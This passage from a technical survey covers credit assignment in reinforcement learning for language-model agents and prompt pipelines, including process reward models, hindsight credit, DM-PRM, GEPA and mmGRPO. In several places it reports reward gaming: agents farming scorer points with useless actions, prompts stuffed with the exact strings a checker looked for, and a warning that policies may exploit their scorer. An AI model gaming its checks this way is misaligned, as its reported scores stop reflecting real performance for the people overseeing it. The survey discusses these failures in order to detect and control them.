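All measures of answer probability work best when the answer is short and has one usual wording. ECA scores only the accepted answer with the fewest tokens, so a document that leads the model towards a different correct wording may receive too little reward. The problem is worse for programs and reports, which can be correct in many forms. Tao and colleagues question whether the probability of one reference solution would still measure progress for such tasks, and suggest using signals from running the code or from smaller goals that a program can check.

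*InfoPO* (2026) computes a step reward without a known answer by hiding a reply from the model and measuring how much this changes the probability of the model's next action. A question to a user earns credit if the reply affects what the model does next. The method gives this reward more weight when the final rewards in a group hardly differ. Because the reward measures only the reply's influence, a question can earn as much from a false reply that misleads the model as from a helpful one.

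## Letting a model score the steps, and testing its scores

A known answer doesn't help much when a task has many correct results, and programs can check only some kinds of tool call. A model that reads the rollout can score any step, such as a search in a failed attempt or a click in a web shop. Training with these scores has raised success rates considerably, but it is harder to show that the scores measure how much each step changed the result.

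### Training a model to judge steps

A process reward model reads a task and the steps so far and scores the latest step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, then used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each test problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

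*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labels with sampling. The method continues a solution several times from each step and labels the step as good if enough continuations reach the right answer. A model trained on these labels then supplied step rewards for PPO. This raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. VinePPO samples similar continuations throughout training, while a process reward model learns before that training to predict their results.

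An automatic label of this kind records whether the model can still succeed after a step, which may differ from whether the step was right. If the bridge model misreads 1937 as 1933 but usually corrects the mistake one step later, the misreading gets a good label. A sound first search gets a bad label if the model nearly always gets the later subtraction wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection and compares several judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Judges are compared by F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

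| Judge | What it learned from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd's automatic labels | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the newer SCAN method | Automatic labels | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompt only | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Rewards for judging final results | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 |

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a similar F1 of 27.7 for automatic labels, and the scores almost completely failed to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. SCAN's result suggests that the method and base model also matter, in addition to the source of the labels.

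The same kind of training helped less with tool use. On AgentProcessBench, the Qwen3-4B-Thinking judge found the first error in only 49.1% of cases.

A prompted judge needs no labels, but it may accept work that isn't finished. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes two remedies. ZeroGUI runs the judge several times and accepts a success only if all the verdicts agree, and ProRe has the judge check the live environment for evidence. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable while a policy trains against them for a long time is still an open problem.

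### How likely an action looks after a success

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, scores an action by how much more common it is among successful attempts than among all attempts from the same point. For an action $a$ after history $h$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}.$$

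Suppose the bridge model asks for the Golden Gate Bridge's opening date in 40% of attempts and then succeeds 80% of the time, while its other queries lead to success 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 44%, and 73% of the successes contain the opening-date query. Dividing 0.73 by 0.40 gives about 1.8, so success is about 1.8 times as likely after that query as it is on average from that point. The retriever in REALM gets its credit from the same calculation.

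According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the practical difficulty is estimating the hindsight probability in the numerator. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the policy itself to estimate this probability. It adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model then assigns to the action it took, averaged over the action's tokens. It divides this value by the mean for all steps in the rollout, which is used in place of $\pi(a \mid h)$, and clips the result.

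That substitution can change how the steps rank. Suppose the model takes a routine action with probability 0.95 whether or not it is given the outcome, so the true ratio is 1. It chooses a decisive query with probability 0.2 without the outcome and 0.6 with it, so the true ratio is 3. Dividing both hindsight probabilities by their mean of 0.775 gives 1.23 for the routine action and 0.77 for the decisive query.

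HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the rollout's discounted reward, normalizes the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage. It removes negative hindsight credit from successful rollouts. Failed rollouts have a reward of 0, so the method can't distinguish their good steps from their bad ones.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. GiGPO was almost as good, with 90.8% and 72.8%. On seven sets of search questions, HCAPO averaged 48.3%, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO and 38.5% for Search-R1. Tan and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. HCAPO's WebShop rollouts averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues credit the hindsight score with removing useless steps, but HCAPO's discounting favours short rollouts even without that score.

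Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, estimate hindsight credit from the rollouts themselves. A direct count fails because most texts occur only once. At a success rate of 25%, a query seen once gets a ratio of 4 if its rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed, which only repeats the final reward. Their method, HPO, therefore turns each step and its history into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for a score $v$ that maximises

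$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful steps}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}[v],$$

with the restriction that the scores of two steps may differ by no more than the distance between their vectors. This limits the variance of the score but introduces bias. If searches for the bridge's opening date and its length lie close together, they must get similar scores although only one of them helps.

HPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on search questions from 39.5% with GRPO to about 44%, and the extra computation took less than 1% of the training time. The successful steps came either from current rollouts or from a fixed collection gathered before training, and the fixed collection gave more consistent results across seeds. Jiang and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone, and it performed only slightly worse. However, scoring steps by their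 similarity to successful attempts can also reward harmless habits that merely accompany success.

### One yes/no question per step

HCAPO and HPO both derive their scores from successful rollouts. Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, instead uses a decision model, a general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. They used a commercial one, Jev 1.13, without training it further. They give the model the task and the log and ask of every step, "did this step make progress toward completing the task?" For ALFWorld, they also explain in the question what counts as progress, such as going to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, and what does not, such as repeating a step.

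If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$ of rollout $i$, the step's credit and its new advantage are

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}, \qquad A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,c_{i,k}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, and $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from GRPO or another method. The minimum of 0.1 keeps tiny differences in score from producing large credits. The weight $w$ is 1 on ALFWorld.

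Steps also get credit when every rollout in a group fails, as happened in 9 of the 16 groups in the first ALFWorld iteration and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. In the failed ALFWorld groups, steps where the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after adding DM-PRM to three training methods.

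| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large and consistent. On familiar rooms, all three runs improved, and the 95% interval for the gain is 17 to 30 points. Its WebShop gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the variation between runs. Also, 91% of WebShop's usual test goals occur in training. On goals never used in training, GRPO reached 69.2% and DM-PRM reached 77.0%, in one run each.

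Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. Runs with scoring took less time than GRPO alone because the agents finished their tasks sooner. Using a large language model as a judge would have cost tens to hundreds of times more per rollout.

As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to all others. After 60 iterations, GRPO with this rule solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Under the rule, the agent increasingly looked around and examined objects, which scored 1 but didn't advance the task. These were single runs, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily. They show that whether step-level credit helps depends on how the steps are scored.

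### A shopping agent that learned to buy less

On WebShop, the plain version of DM-PRM would have wrongly trained the agent to favor searching over buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model gives most purchases a low score. Searches score well because they are usually sensible. Fan and colleagues found this pattern by averaging the scores for each kind of action in the first iteration, before any update.

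| Action on WebShop | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| All steps | 0.20 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |

With the group's overall mean as the baseline, the average purchase gets negative credit and the average search gets positive credit. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations. On ALFWorld, the actions that complete a task all scored above average, so the same check raised no concern.

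For WebShop, Fan and colleagues therefore compare each action only with others of the same kind in the group, such as purchases with purchases. If a purchase scores 0.30 and the mean purchase 0.08, it now gets positive credit, while a search with the average score for searches gets none. Within each group, the credit for each kind of action sums to zero, so only the final reward influences how often the agent buys. A baseline that depends on the chosen action would bias an ordinary policy gradient, but here the change is deliberate because it removes the scorer's tendency to favor browsing. Fan and colleagues also lowered the weight $w$ to 0.3, because at 1 the agent didn't learn to buy until late in training.

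### What it means to tell the scorer the outcome

The last line of every log given to the decision model records whether the episode succeeded. The scores therefore distribute a known result among the steps and are not independent evidence of success. The WebShop question includes an explicit instruction to use the result: if the purchase was right, so was opening that product. In one pair of rollouts on the same task, the purchase scored above 0.9 in the successful rollout and below 0.1 in the failed one.

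On ALFWorld, the scores reflect more than whether the episode succeeded. Over the first 25 iterations of one run, the kind of action explained 39% of the variation in scores, while the outcome explained only 7%. An action with no effect got the same low score in successful and failed episodes.

Knowing the outcome still changes what a score means. The causal effect of a search depends on the situation before it and on what tends to happen afterwards. If the bridge model finds both years and then writes "45", the slip doesn't make the searches any worse, but a judge who knows the answer was wrong may score them lower. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bias in judges of agents that look for the files a software repair should change. Judges who could see later steps systematically shifted blame to different steps.

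This doesn't rule out using the outcome in training. The exact hindsight ratio also depends on the outcome, and the ratio gives the correct value of an action when averaged over many attempts. He and colleagues accept that hindsight scores can be good training signals but distinguish them from a step's effect in a particular rollout.

### Comparing scores with replayed alternatives

Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) checked step scores against restored-state comparisons in ALFWorld. The policy was a fixed, untrained seven-billion-parameter model. At four points in each of 43 rollouts, Zhang ran the original action and four sampled alternatives, with 16 continuations for each action. The measured effect is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for a total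 of 27,520 continuations.

The repetition shows how reliable the replays themselves are. The table compares the second set with growing portions of the first.

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The two sets agree fairly well about the large effects but poorly about the overall ranking. Pearson correlation (95% interval 0.55 to 0.84) compares the sizes of the effects, so a few large ones can dominate it. Spearman correlation (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52) uses only their order, so the many steps with effects near zero count as much as the others. Only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect clearly different from zero. Rankings within a single rollout agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60, but 14 of the 43 rollouts had too little variation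 to compute a correlation.

The audit tested step scores that followed HCAPO's formula and scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. In older replays with three continuations per action, the judge's scores had a median within-rollout correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects (interval 0.03 to 0.17). This result is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, $p$ = 0.0024). The median for the HCAPO-style scores was 0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.08). Noise in the replays pushes these correlations towards zero, so the true relationships may be stronger. With 16 continuations, the medians rose to 0.78 for the judge and 0.20 for the HCAPO-style scores, but they came from only 13 and 23 rollouts, respectively, and both intervals were wide and reached zero.

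Zhang also asked whether the scores help to repair failures. For each of 30 failed rollouts, Zhang used the score to pick one of the four points, and the first set of replays to pick the best alternative action there. The second set tested that action. With HCAPO-style scores, the repair succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the original action at the same point. But it beat the same procedure at a randomly chosen point by only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Most of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a better action, wherever the repair takes place.

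Zhang claims only that agreement about the size of effects does not establish a reliable ranking, and that a repair can succeed without confirming that the score found the right place for it. Zhang expressly does not claim that hindsight credit fails in general.

A small training test doesn't settle the matter either. Starting from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 77 of 128 tasks, Zhang ran six updates with hindsight information and, separately, six with that information hidden. The model trained with hindsight solved 70 tasks, and the one trained without it solved 72. In the hindsight run, only 7 of 96 groups had any difference in reward and about 9% of steps received any hindsight credit, so hindsight had little chance to help.

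### How a score can help without ranking the steps

Policy gradients compare different actions after the same history, while a ranking of steps compares actions after different histories. Adding an amount that depends only on the history to each action's score leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking. The table gives an invented example in which the model chooses between two equally probable actions at each of two points.

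| Choice | True advantage | Score | Score minus the mean at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good first query | +0.02 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Poor first query | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Read the year as 1937 | +0.30 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Read the year as 1933 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

In a rollout with both good choices, the query gets a higher score than reading the year, although reading the year matters 15 times as much. Training on the score still makes both good choices more likely.

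The reverse also happens. A judge might rank WebShop purchases correctly but still score buying below going back to the search page, so training would discourage buying.

Scores and replays can also disagree because a replay measures a step's effect under the current policy. If the policy can't yet heat food in ALFWorld, fetching the potato doesn't change its success rate, because every continuation fails. The decision model can still reward the fetch, and that credit becomes useful once the policy learns to heat the potato. DM-PRM's advantage began in such a period, when most groups contained only failures. A score could therefore match replayed effects poorly at the stage of training where it helps most.

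Fan and colleagues measured training gains but did not compare the decision model's scores with the results of replaying alternative actions. Zhang made that comparison for other scores, and only with a fixed policy. Both studies used ALFWorld, so they provide little evidence about web search or services with lasting effects. A direct test of the decision model's scores would save states from several stages of a DM-PRM run, score the original action and its alternatives in each state, and compare the differences in score with the differences in success.

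### When a log leaves even the sign open

Some cases require replays because the same log can be compatible with opposite effects. Chenchen Zhang's survey proves this with an abstract case in which a hidden variable with two equally likely values determines the action, and the reward is always 1. The earlier example of two search engines has the same structure. The table shows the result each engine would give in two possible worlds, with 1 for success.

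| Hidden condition | Engine used | World 1: A | World 1: B | World 2: A | World 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not hold | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using A instead of B has an average effect of +½ in world 1 and −½ in world 2, but the visible text, the engine used and the result have the same probabilities in both. Any score computed from these alone has the same distribution in both worlds, so it can't give the correct sign in each. A judging model might have information from outside the log about which engine is better.

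The proof depends on something outside the text influencing the choice of action. He and colleagues show that this problem disappears under three conditions: the model's input consists only of logged text, its sampling randomness is independent of the task and the environment, and the tools behave reproducibly. The model's choice after a given text is then effectively a random experiment, so the average result after each action measures that action's effect, provided each action sometimes occurs.

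Ordinary policy sampling with complete logs can meet these conditions. The conditions fail if another program chooses the engine using information it doesn't record, or if the software shortens the model's context without logging what it removed. Even when they hold, the effect is an average over many continuations from the same text, which a single rollout can't provide. He et al. ran eight continuations from each of 190 points and still couldn't reliably identify the individual steps that mattered.

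### Controls for a claim of better credit

Chenchen Zhang's survey separates effects measured from restored states, effects inferred from logs under explicit assumptions, a model's predictions of what would have happened, and scores that merely predict success. Any of these can be useful in training, but only the first two support a causal claim. A study that claims better credit assignment should pass these controls:

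- State which alternatives each step competes with, which policy completes the rollout, and which checker and step limit apply. A different choice measures a different effect.
- Compare the scores with replayed alternatives on a sample of restored states. Repeat the replays with new random seeds and report how well the two sets agree on the ranking, including ties.
- Hide the outcome and the later steps from the scorer and measure how far the scores move.
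- Shuffle the scores among the steps of each rollout and train on the result, as with the random-target control. If the gain remains, it did not come from identifying the right steps.
- Replace the scoring model with a simple rule, to see whether its judgement adds anything.
- Average the credit for each kind of action before the first update, and check that the actions needed to finish the task don't get negative credit as a group.
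- If the scores choose where to repair a failure, repeat the repair at random points with the same rule for choosing the new action.
- Report how many groups have different rewards and how many steps receive nonzero credit. Without these numbers, a result of "no difference" may only mean that the scores were hardly used.
- Give every method the same starting model, tasks and number of rollouts, use several seeds, and count the cost of scoring.
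- Track the scores and the real success rate separately on tasks never used in training. If the scores keep rising while success stalls, the policy may be learning to exploit the scorer.

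## Pipelines made of several models or prompts

Many pipelines divide a task between parts that developers tune separately. A pipeline for search questions might use one model call to write the query, a retriever to find passages, a second call to read them and write an answer, and a third to review that answer. The parts may have different prompts or weights, but the trainer gets only one score at the end. That score is a poor guide to any single part, because a part can look bad when another failed, and changing one part changes what the next one receives.

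### When a better part lowers the score

Suppose a query writer finds the evidence for 60 of 100 questions, and the reader answers 90% of those correctly and none of the others. The pipeline then answers 54 questions correctly. The reader gives a wrong answer in all 46 failures, but in 40 of them the query writer had not found the evidence.

The trainer now improves the query writer so that it finds the evidence for 80% of questions. But the new queries often return tables, and the reader's prompt was written for prose. The reader now answers only 60% of questions correctly when it has the evidence, so the final score falls to 48%. Retuning the reader for tables brings its accuracy back to 90%, but it would then get only 70% right with passages from the old queries.

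| | Reader tuned to old queries | Reader tuned to new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Old query writer | 54% | 42% |
| New query writer | 48% | 72% |

Either change alone lowers the score, so a trainer who changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements stays at 54% and never reaches 72%.

### Searching over prompts with a final score

DSPy, a framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a pipeline as a program made of modules, each a model call with its own prompt. To improve the prompts, it runs the program on training questions and keeps the rollouts with good final scores. It then adds each module's inputs and outputs from those rollouts to that module's prompt as worked examples. Fine-tuning on successful rollouts uses the same filtering but changes the weights instead of the prompts. Because both methods select rollouts by their final scores, they also copy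 lucky and useless steps.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which adds a search over instructions. A language model reads summaries of the data and the program and proposes several instructions for each module. MIPRO then tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of questions, using a statistical model of the results to choose which combination to try next. It periodically tests the most promising combination on the full training set. With an eight-billion-parameter model, MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy.

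Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time, which was no more effective and much slower. MIPRO's statistical model covers the choices for all modules jointly, so it can find the 72% combination if it happens to try both changes together. It may never do so, because a search may test only a dozen combinations, and there are 5,184 if each of two modules has 12 sets of examples and 6 instructions to choose from.

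### Rewriting prompts after reading the failures

MIPRO's search sees only scores. GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also uses the text of the rollouts. It starts with a pool containing only the original prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a version of the pipeline from the pool and one module to change, taking the modules in turn.
2. Run that version on a few training questions, and record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any text from the checker, such as a compiler error.
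3. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the module's instructions.
4. Run the new version on the same questions. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.

GEPA chooses which version of the prompts to build on from those that score best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. A version with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it solves questions the others fail. On four tasks, GEPA with this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points when it always built on the version with the best average.

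Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO reached 48.9 and a later version of MIPRO reached 47.8. GEPA used an average of 3,936 rollouts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used for validation, and it needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% against GEPA's 32%.

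These gains may not come from reading the failures. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a much simpler method that doesn't use failed rollouts. A language model writes prompts from a few random training examples, and the method keeps the prompt that scores best on validation questions. The table shows scores with GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Generate and select |
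|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (hiding private details) | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average of six tasks | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Average rollouts | – | 3,936 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The tied averages slightly overstate how well the simple method did. Its first HoVer run scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts, and Chen then extended that run to about GEPA's budget. Using the first score would lower the method's average to 59.6. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, most of the improvement over the original prompts required no diagnosis. GEPA kept its lead on HotpotQA even when the simple method got 6,120 rollouts, which fits the idea that written feedback helps most when an error could lie in any of several steps.

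When a prompt is chosen from many candidates for its high validation score, that score is partly due to luck and may not carry over to new questions. On one instruction-following task, the prompt that the simple method chose scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on new questions. On LiveBench-Math, extra rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

### What a written diagnosis adds, and how it goes wrong

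A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per rollout. If the bridge pipeline answers 50, the score is 0 whether the query writer asked for the bridge's length or the reader mistook 1933 for the opening year. The log shows which error occurred, because the passages contain 1937 only if the reader made the mistake.

*Beyond the Harness* (2026) builds this check into a pipeline that turns questions into database queries. After a failure, a language model compares the correct query with the text that each part received. If the selected evidence contained the needed fact but the summary omitted it, the summarizer's prompt is at fault. If the summary was adequate but the query was still wrong, the instructions for writing queries are at fault.

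Text feedback can also help when every rollout fails and GRPO has no signal. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a path between two points in a graph, a task it almost never solved at first. With scores alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 updates. When GEPA also rewrote the prompts, using feedback on where each path broke, the reward began to rise after about 50 updates.

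But a diagnosis is a model's guess about a cause, and a wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether agents that reflect on a failure go on to avoid it. Agents that detected the failure, found the step and explained it correctly avoided repeating the failure significantly more often. Finding the right step alone was associated with repeating it.

Poor feedback makes wrong explanations more likely. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents that write down lessons from their failures and then keep relying on false ones. Agents did this in 17% of cases when they had unit tests, which report what failed, and in 32–82% when they learned only whether they had succeeded. The tasks also differed, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. However, using a program to extract the failed steps from the log and add them to the reflection prompt also reduced the problem,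 which supports the view that feedback matters.

*Beyond the Harness* blames exactly one part, which is also wrong when the parts are mismatched. In the two-part example, the new queries and the old reader each work as intended. A diagnoser could plausibly blame the queries for returning tables, and the trainer would then undo the improvement to the queries.

A correct diagnosis can be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195 over two rounds on command-line tasks. Much of the new text was lessons for single named tasks, including the exact strings the checker looked for. Such lessons raise the score on those tasks without making the agent better at others.

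Prompt edits seem to work best for errors that an instruction can fix. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, largely by specifying the answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that the largest gains tended to follow diagnoses of concrete mistakes, such as picking the wrong phrase from a passage, while harder mathematical failures may need more than a new prompt.

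### GRPO for each module

Changing the weights can improve a pipeline further, but GRPO needs groups of comparable outputs, and a pipeline's rollouts may call different modules a different number of times. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) address this with mmGRPO in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*. They run the pipeline 12 times on a question and group the outputs by module and call number, so the second call to the query writer from each rollout goes into the same group. Each output gets the final score of its rollout, and the usual GRPO formula turns the scores in a group into advantages. If some rollouts never made a particular call, the method can repeat other entries to fill the group.

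The outputs in a group may answer different inputs, unlike in ordinary GRPO. Suppose the query writer finds the evidence in six of the 12 rollouts and the reader succeeds in five of those. The reader's outputs in the other six get an advantage of −0.85, even though the passages it received didn't contain the answer. This mostly adds noise rather than bias, because what the reader writes in one rollout doesn't affect the scores of the others.

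Training both modules at once does not necessarily solve the mismatch either. In the two-part example, let $p$ be the probability that the query writer uses the new style and $q$ the probability that the reader uses the new way of reading. The effect of a new-style query on the score is

$$-6(1-q) + 30q,$$

which is positive only if $q > 1/6$. Similarly, the new way of reading pays off only if $p > 1/3$. If both new behaviours are rare at first, the policy gradient makes them rarer.

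Ziems and colleagues trained for 750 updates with four questions each, using 36,000 rollouts in total. The table gives average scores for two eight-billion-parameter models on three tasks, with three seeds each.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts and weights | 66.3 |
| Prompt search with MIPROv2 | 70.0 |
| mmGRPO | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2, then mmGRPO | 73.4 |

mmGRPO took 18.7 hours on two H100 processors and the prompt search 1.4 hours on one, so the last 1.2 points over prompt search cost about 27 times as much processor time. Doing the prompt search first probably helps because GRPO then starts with more successful rollouts. On claim checking, training changed how the modules worked together. The query writer switched from full sentences to keywords, and the module that takes notes began to record which facts the search had not yet confirmed.

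The claim-checking score with Qwen3-8B rose further, from 71.0 to 75.3, when Ziems and colleagues kept each rollout whole instead of splitting it by module. They also changed the loss and tuned the batch sizes for that run, so keeping rollouts whole may not be the reason for the gain.

### Tuning prompts and weights together

Neither comparison gives prompt tuning and weight training equal budgets. GEPA beat GRPO using a sixth of the rollouts, while mmGRPO slightly beat prompt search using far more computation. GRPO also gained little on most of the tasks in the GEPA comparison, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed GEPA's lead.

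Tiwari and colleagues alternate between prompt search and weight training. Before every six weight updates, they use GEPA to evolve four or eight prompts for the current model, then spread each question's rollouts across those prompts. The combination matched the best accuracy of weight training alone with a third as many updates on two tasks and about 70% as many on mathematics. The prompt search also uses rollouts, so the total saving may be smaller. The combination's projected final accuracy, based on curves fitted to the results, was also higher on all three tasks, for example 25.0% instead of 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer.

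On the same task, the trained weights solved 21.2% of questions with the evolved prompts and 11.6% with the original prompt. The untrained weights with the evolved prompts solved 10.6%. The 11.6% is well below what ordinary weight training achieves, presumably because these weights had adapted to the evolved prompts. Deploying such a model with a different prompt could therefore lose much of the gain.

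### A learned score for each part

Running the whole pipeline to test every change is expensive. Optimas, from Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, trains a model to score each part's output directly. To collect training data, it runs the pipeline up to part $k$, samples two outputs, and runs the remaining parts from each one several times. The output with the higher average final score is $y^+$ and the other is $y^-$. The local score $r_k$ then learns to rank them by minimising

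$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y^+) - r_k(x_k, y^-)\big),$$

where $x_k$ is the part's input and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The trainer can now improve each part against its own score, using prompt search for a prompt, reinforcement learning for weights, or sampling for a choice between models.

The local scores go out of date when any part changes. After an update to the reader, the same query may lead to a different final result, and later parts receive inputs that their scores have never covered. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change. It accepts a change only if the final score rises on a validation set.

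| Task | Unoptimized | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

DSPy used the equivalent of about 790 full rollouts per task and Optimas about 710. The local scores picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time, while GPT-4o with 20 examples managed 49.5%, no better than chance. The GPT-4o result is a reason to doubt any method in which a model judges a part's output without running the rest. GEPA also relies on a model's judgement, but it reruns the pipeline before accepting an edit.

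Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a point where changing any one part alone can't improve the final score. The 54% pipeline in the two-part example is such a point, so the proof doesn't rule out Optimas getting stuck there.

### Replacing one agent's message

When the parts are agents that message one another, a trainer can apply the restored-state comparison to a whole message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called C3. C3 samples alternative messages from the same agent, lets the later agents finish from each one, and scores each message by its result minus the average result of the others. If the later agents depend only on what the log records, the log is enough to restore the state.

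In the C3 training experiment, one agent planned a solution to a mathematics problem and another carried it out. C3 used eight rollouts per problem, sampling two plans and four solutions for each plan. With answers limited to 512 tokens, it scored 82.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same group-based advantage and 69.3% with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 gained 2.3 points over the starting model on four test sets, and the critic gained 1.2.

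Unbiased estimates can still be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues compared four alternative messages from the first agent, with four continuations of each. They ranked the messages separately using each half of the continuations and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of the decline came from a weaker signal, since the first message in the ten-agent chain made almost no difference to the result.

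### Removing an agent, and Shapley values

Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove it and see how much the score drops. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this for pairs of agents in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, with gains that varied across models and datasets. But the next agent then receives an empty message, which it may never have seen in training, so part of the drop may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues show that this error is the same for every message the removed agent might have sent. It therefore doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

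As with single steps, removal counts joint contributions more than once. In the two-part example, both changes together raise the score by 18 points, from 54% to 72%. Undoing only the change to the query writer lowers the score by 30 points, and undoing only the change to the reader lowers it by 24, so the two credits add up to 54 points.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the changes could happen. The new query writer adds −6 points if it comes first and +30 if it comes second, an average of 12. The new reader adds −12 or +24, an average of 6. The credits now add up to 18. In general, for a set $\mathcal{N}$ of $n$ agents, with $v(S)$ as the score that a subset $S$ achieves, agent $m$ gets

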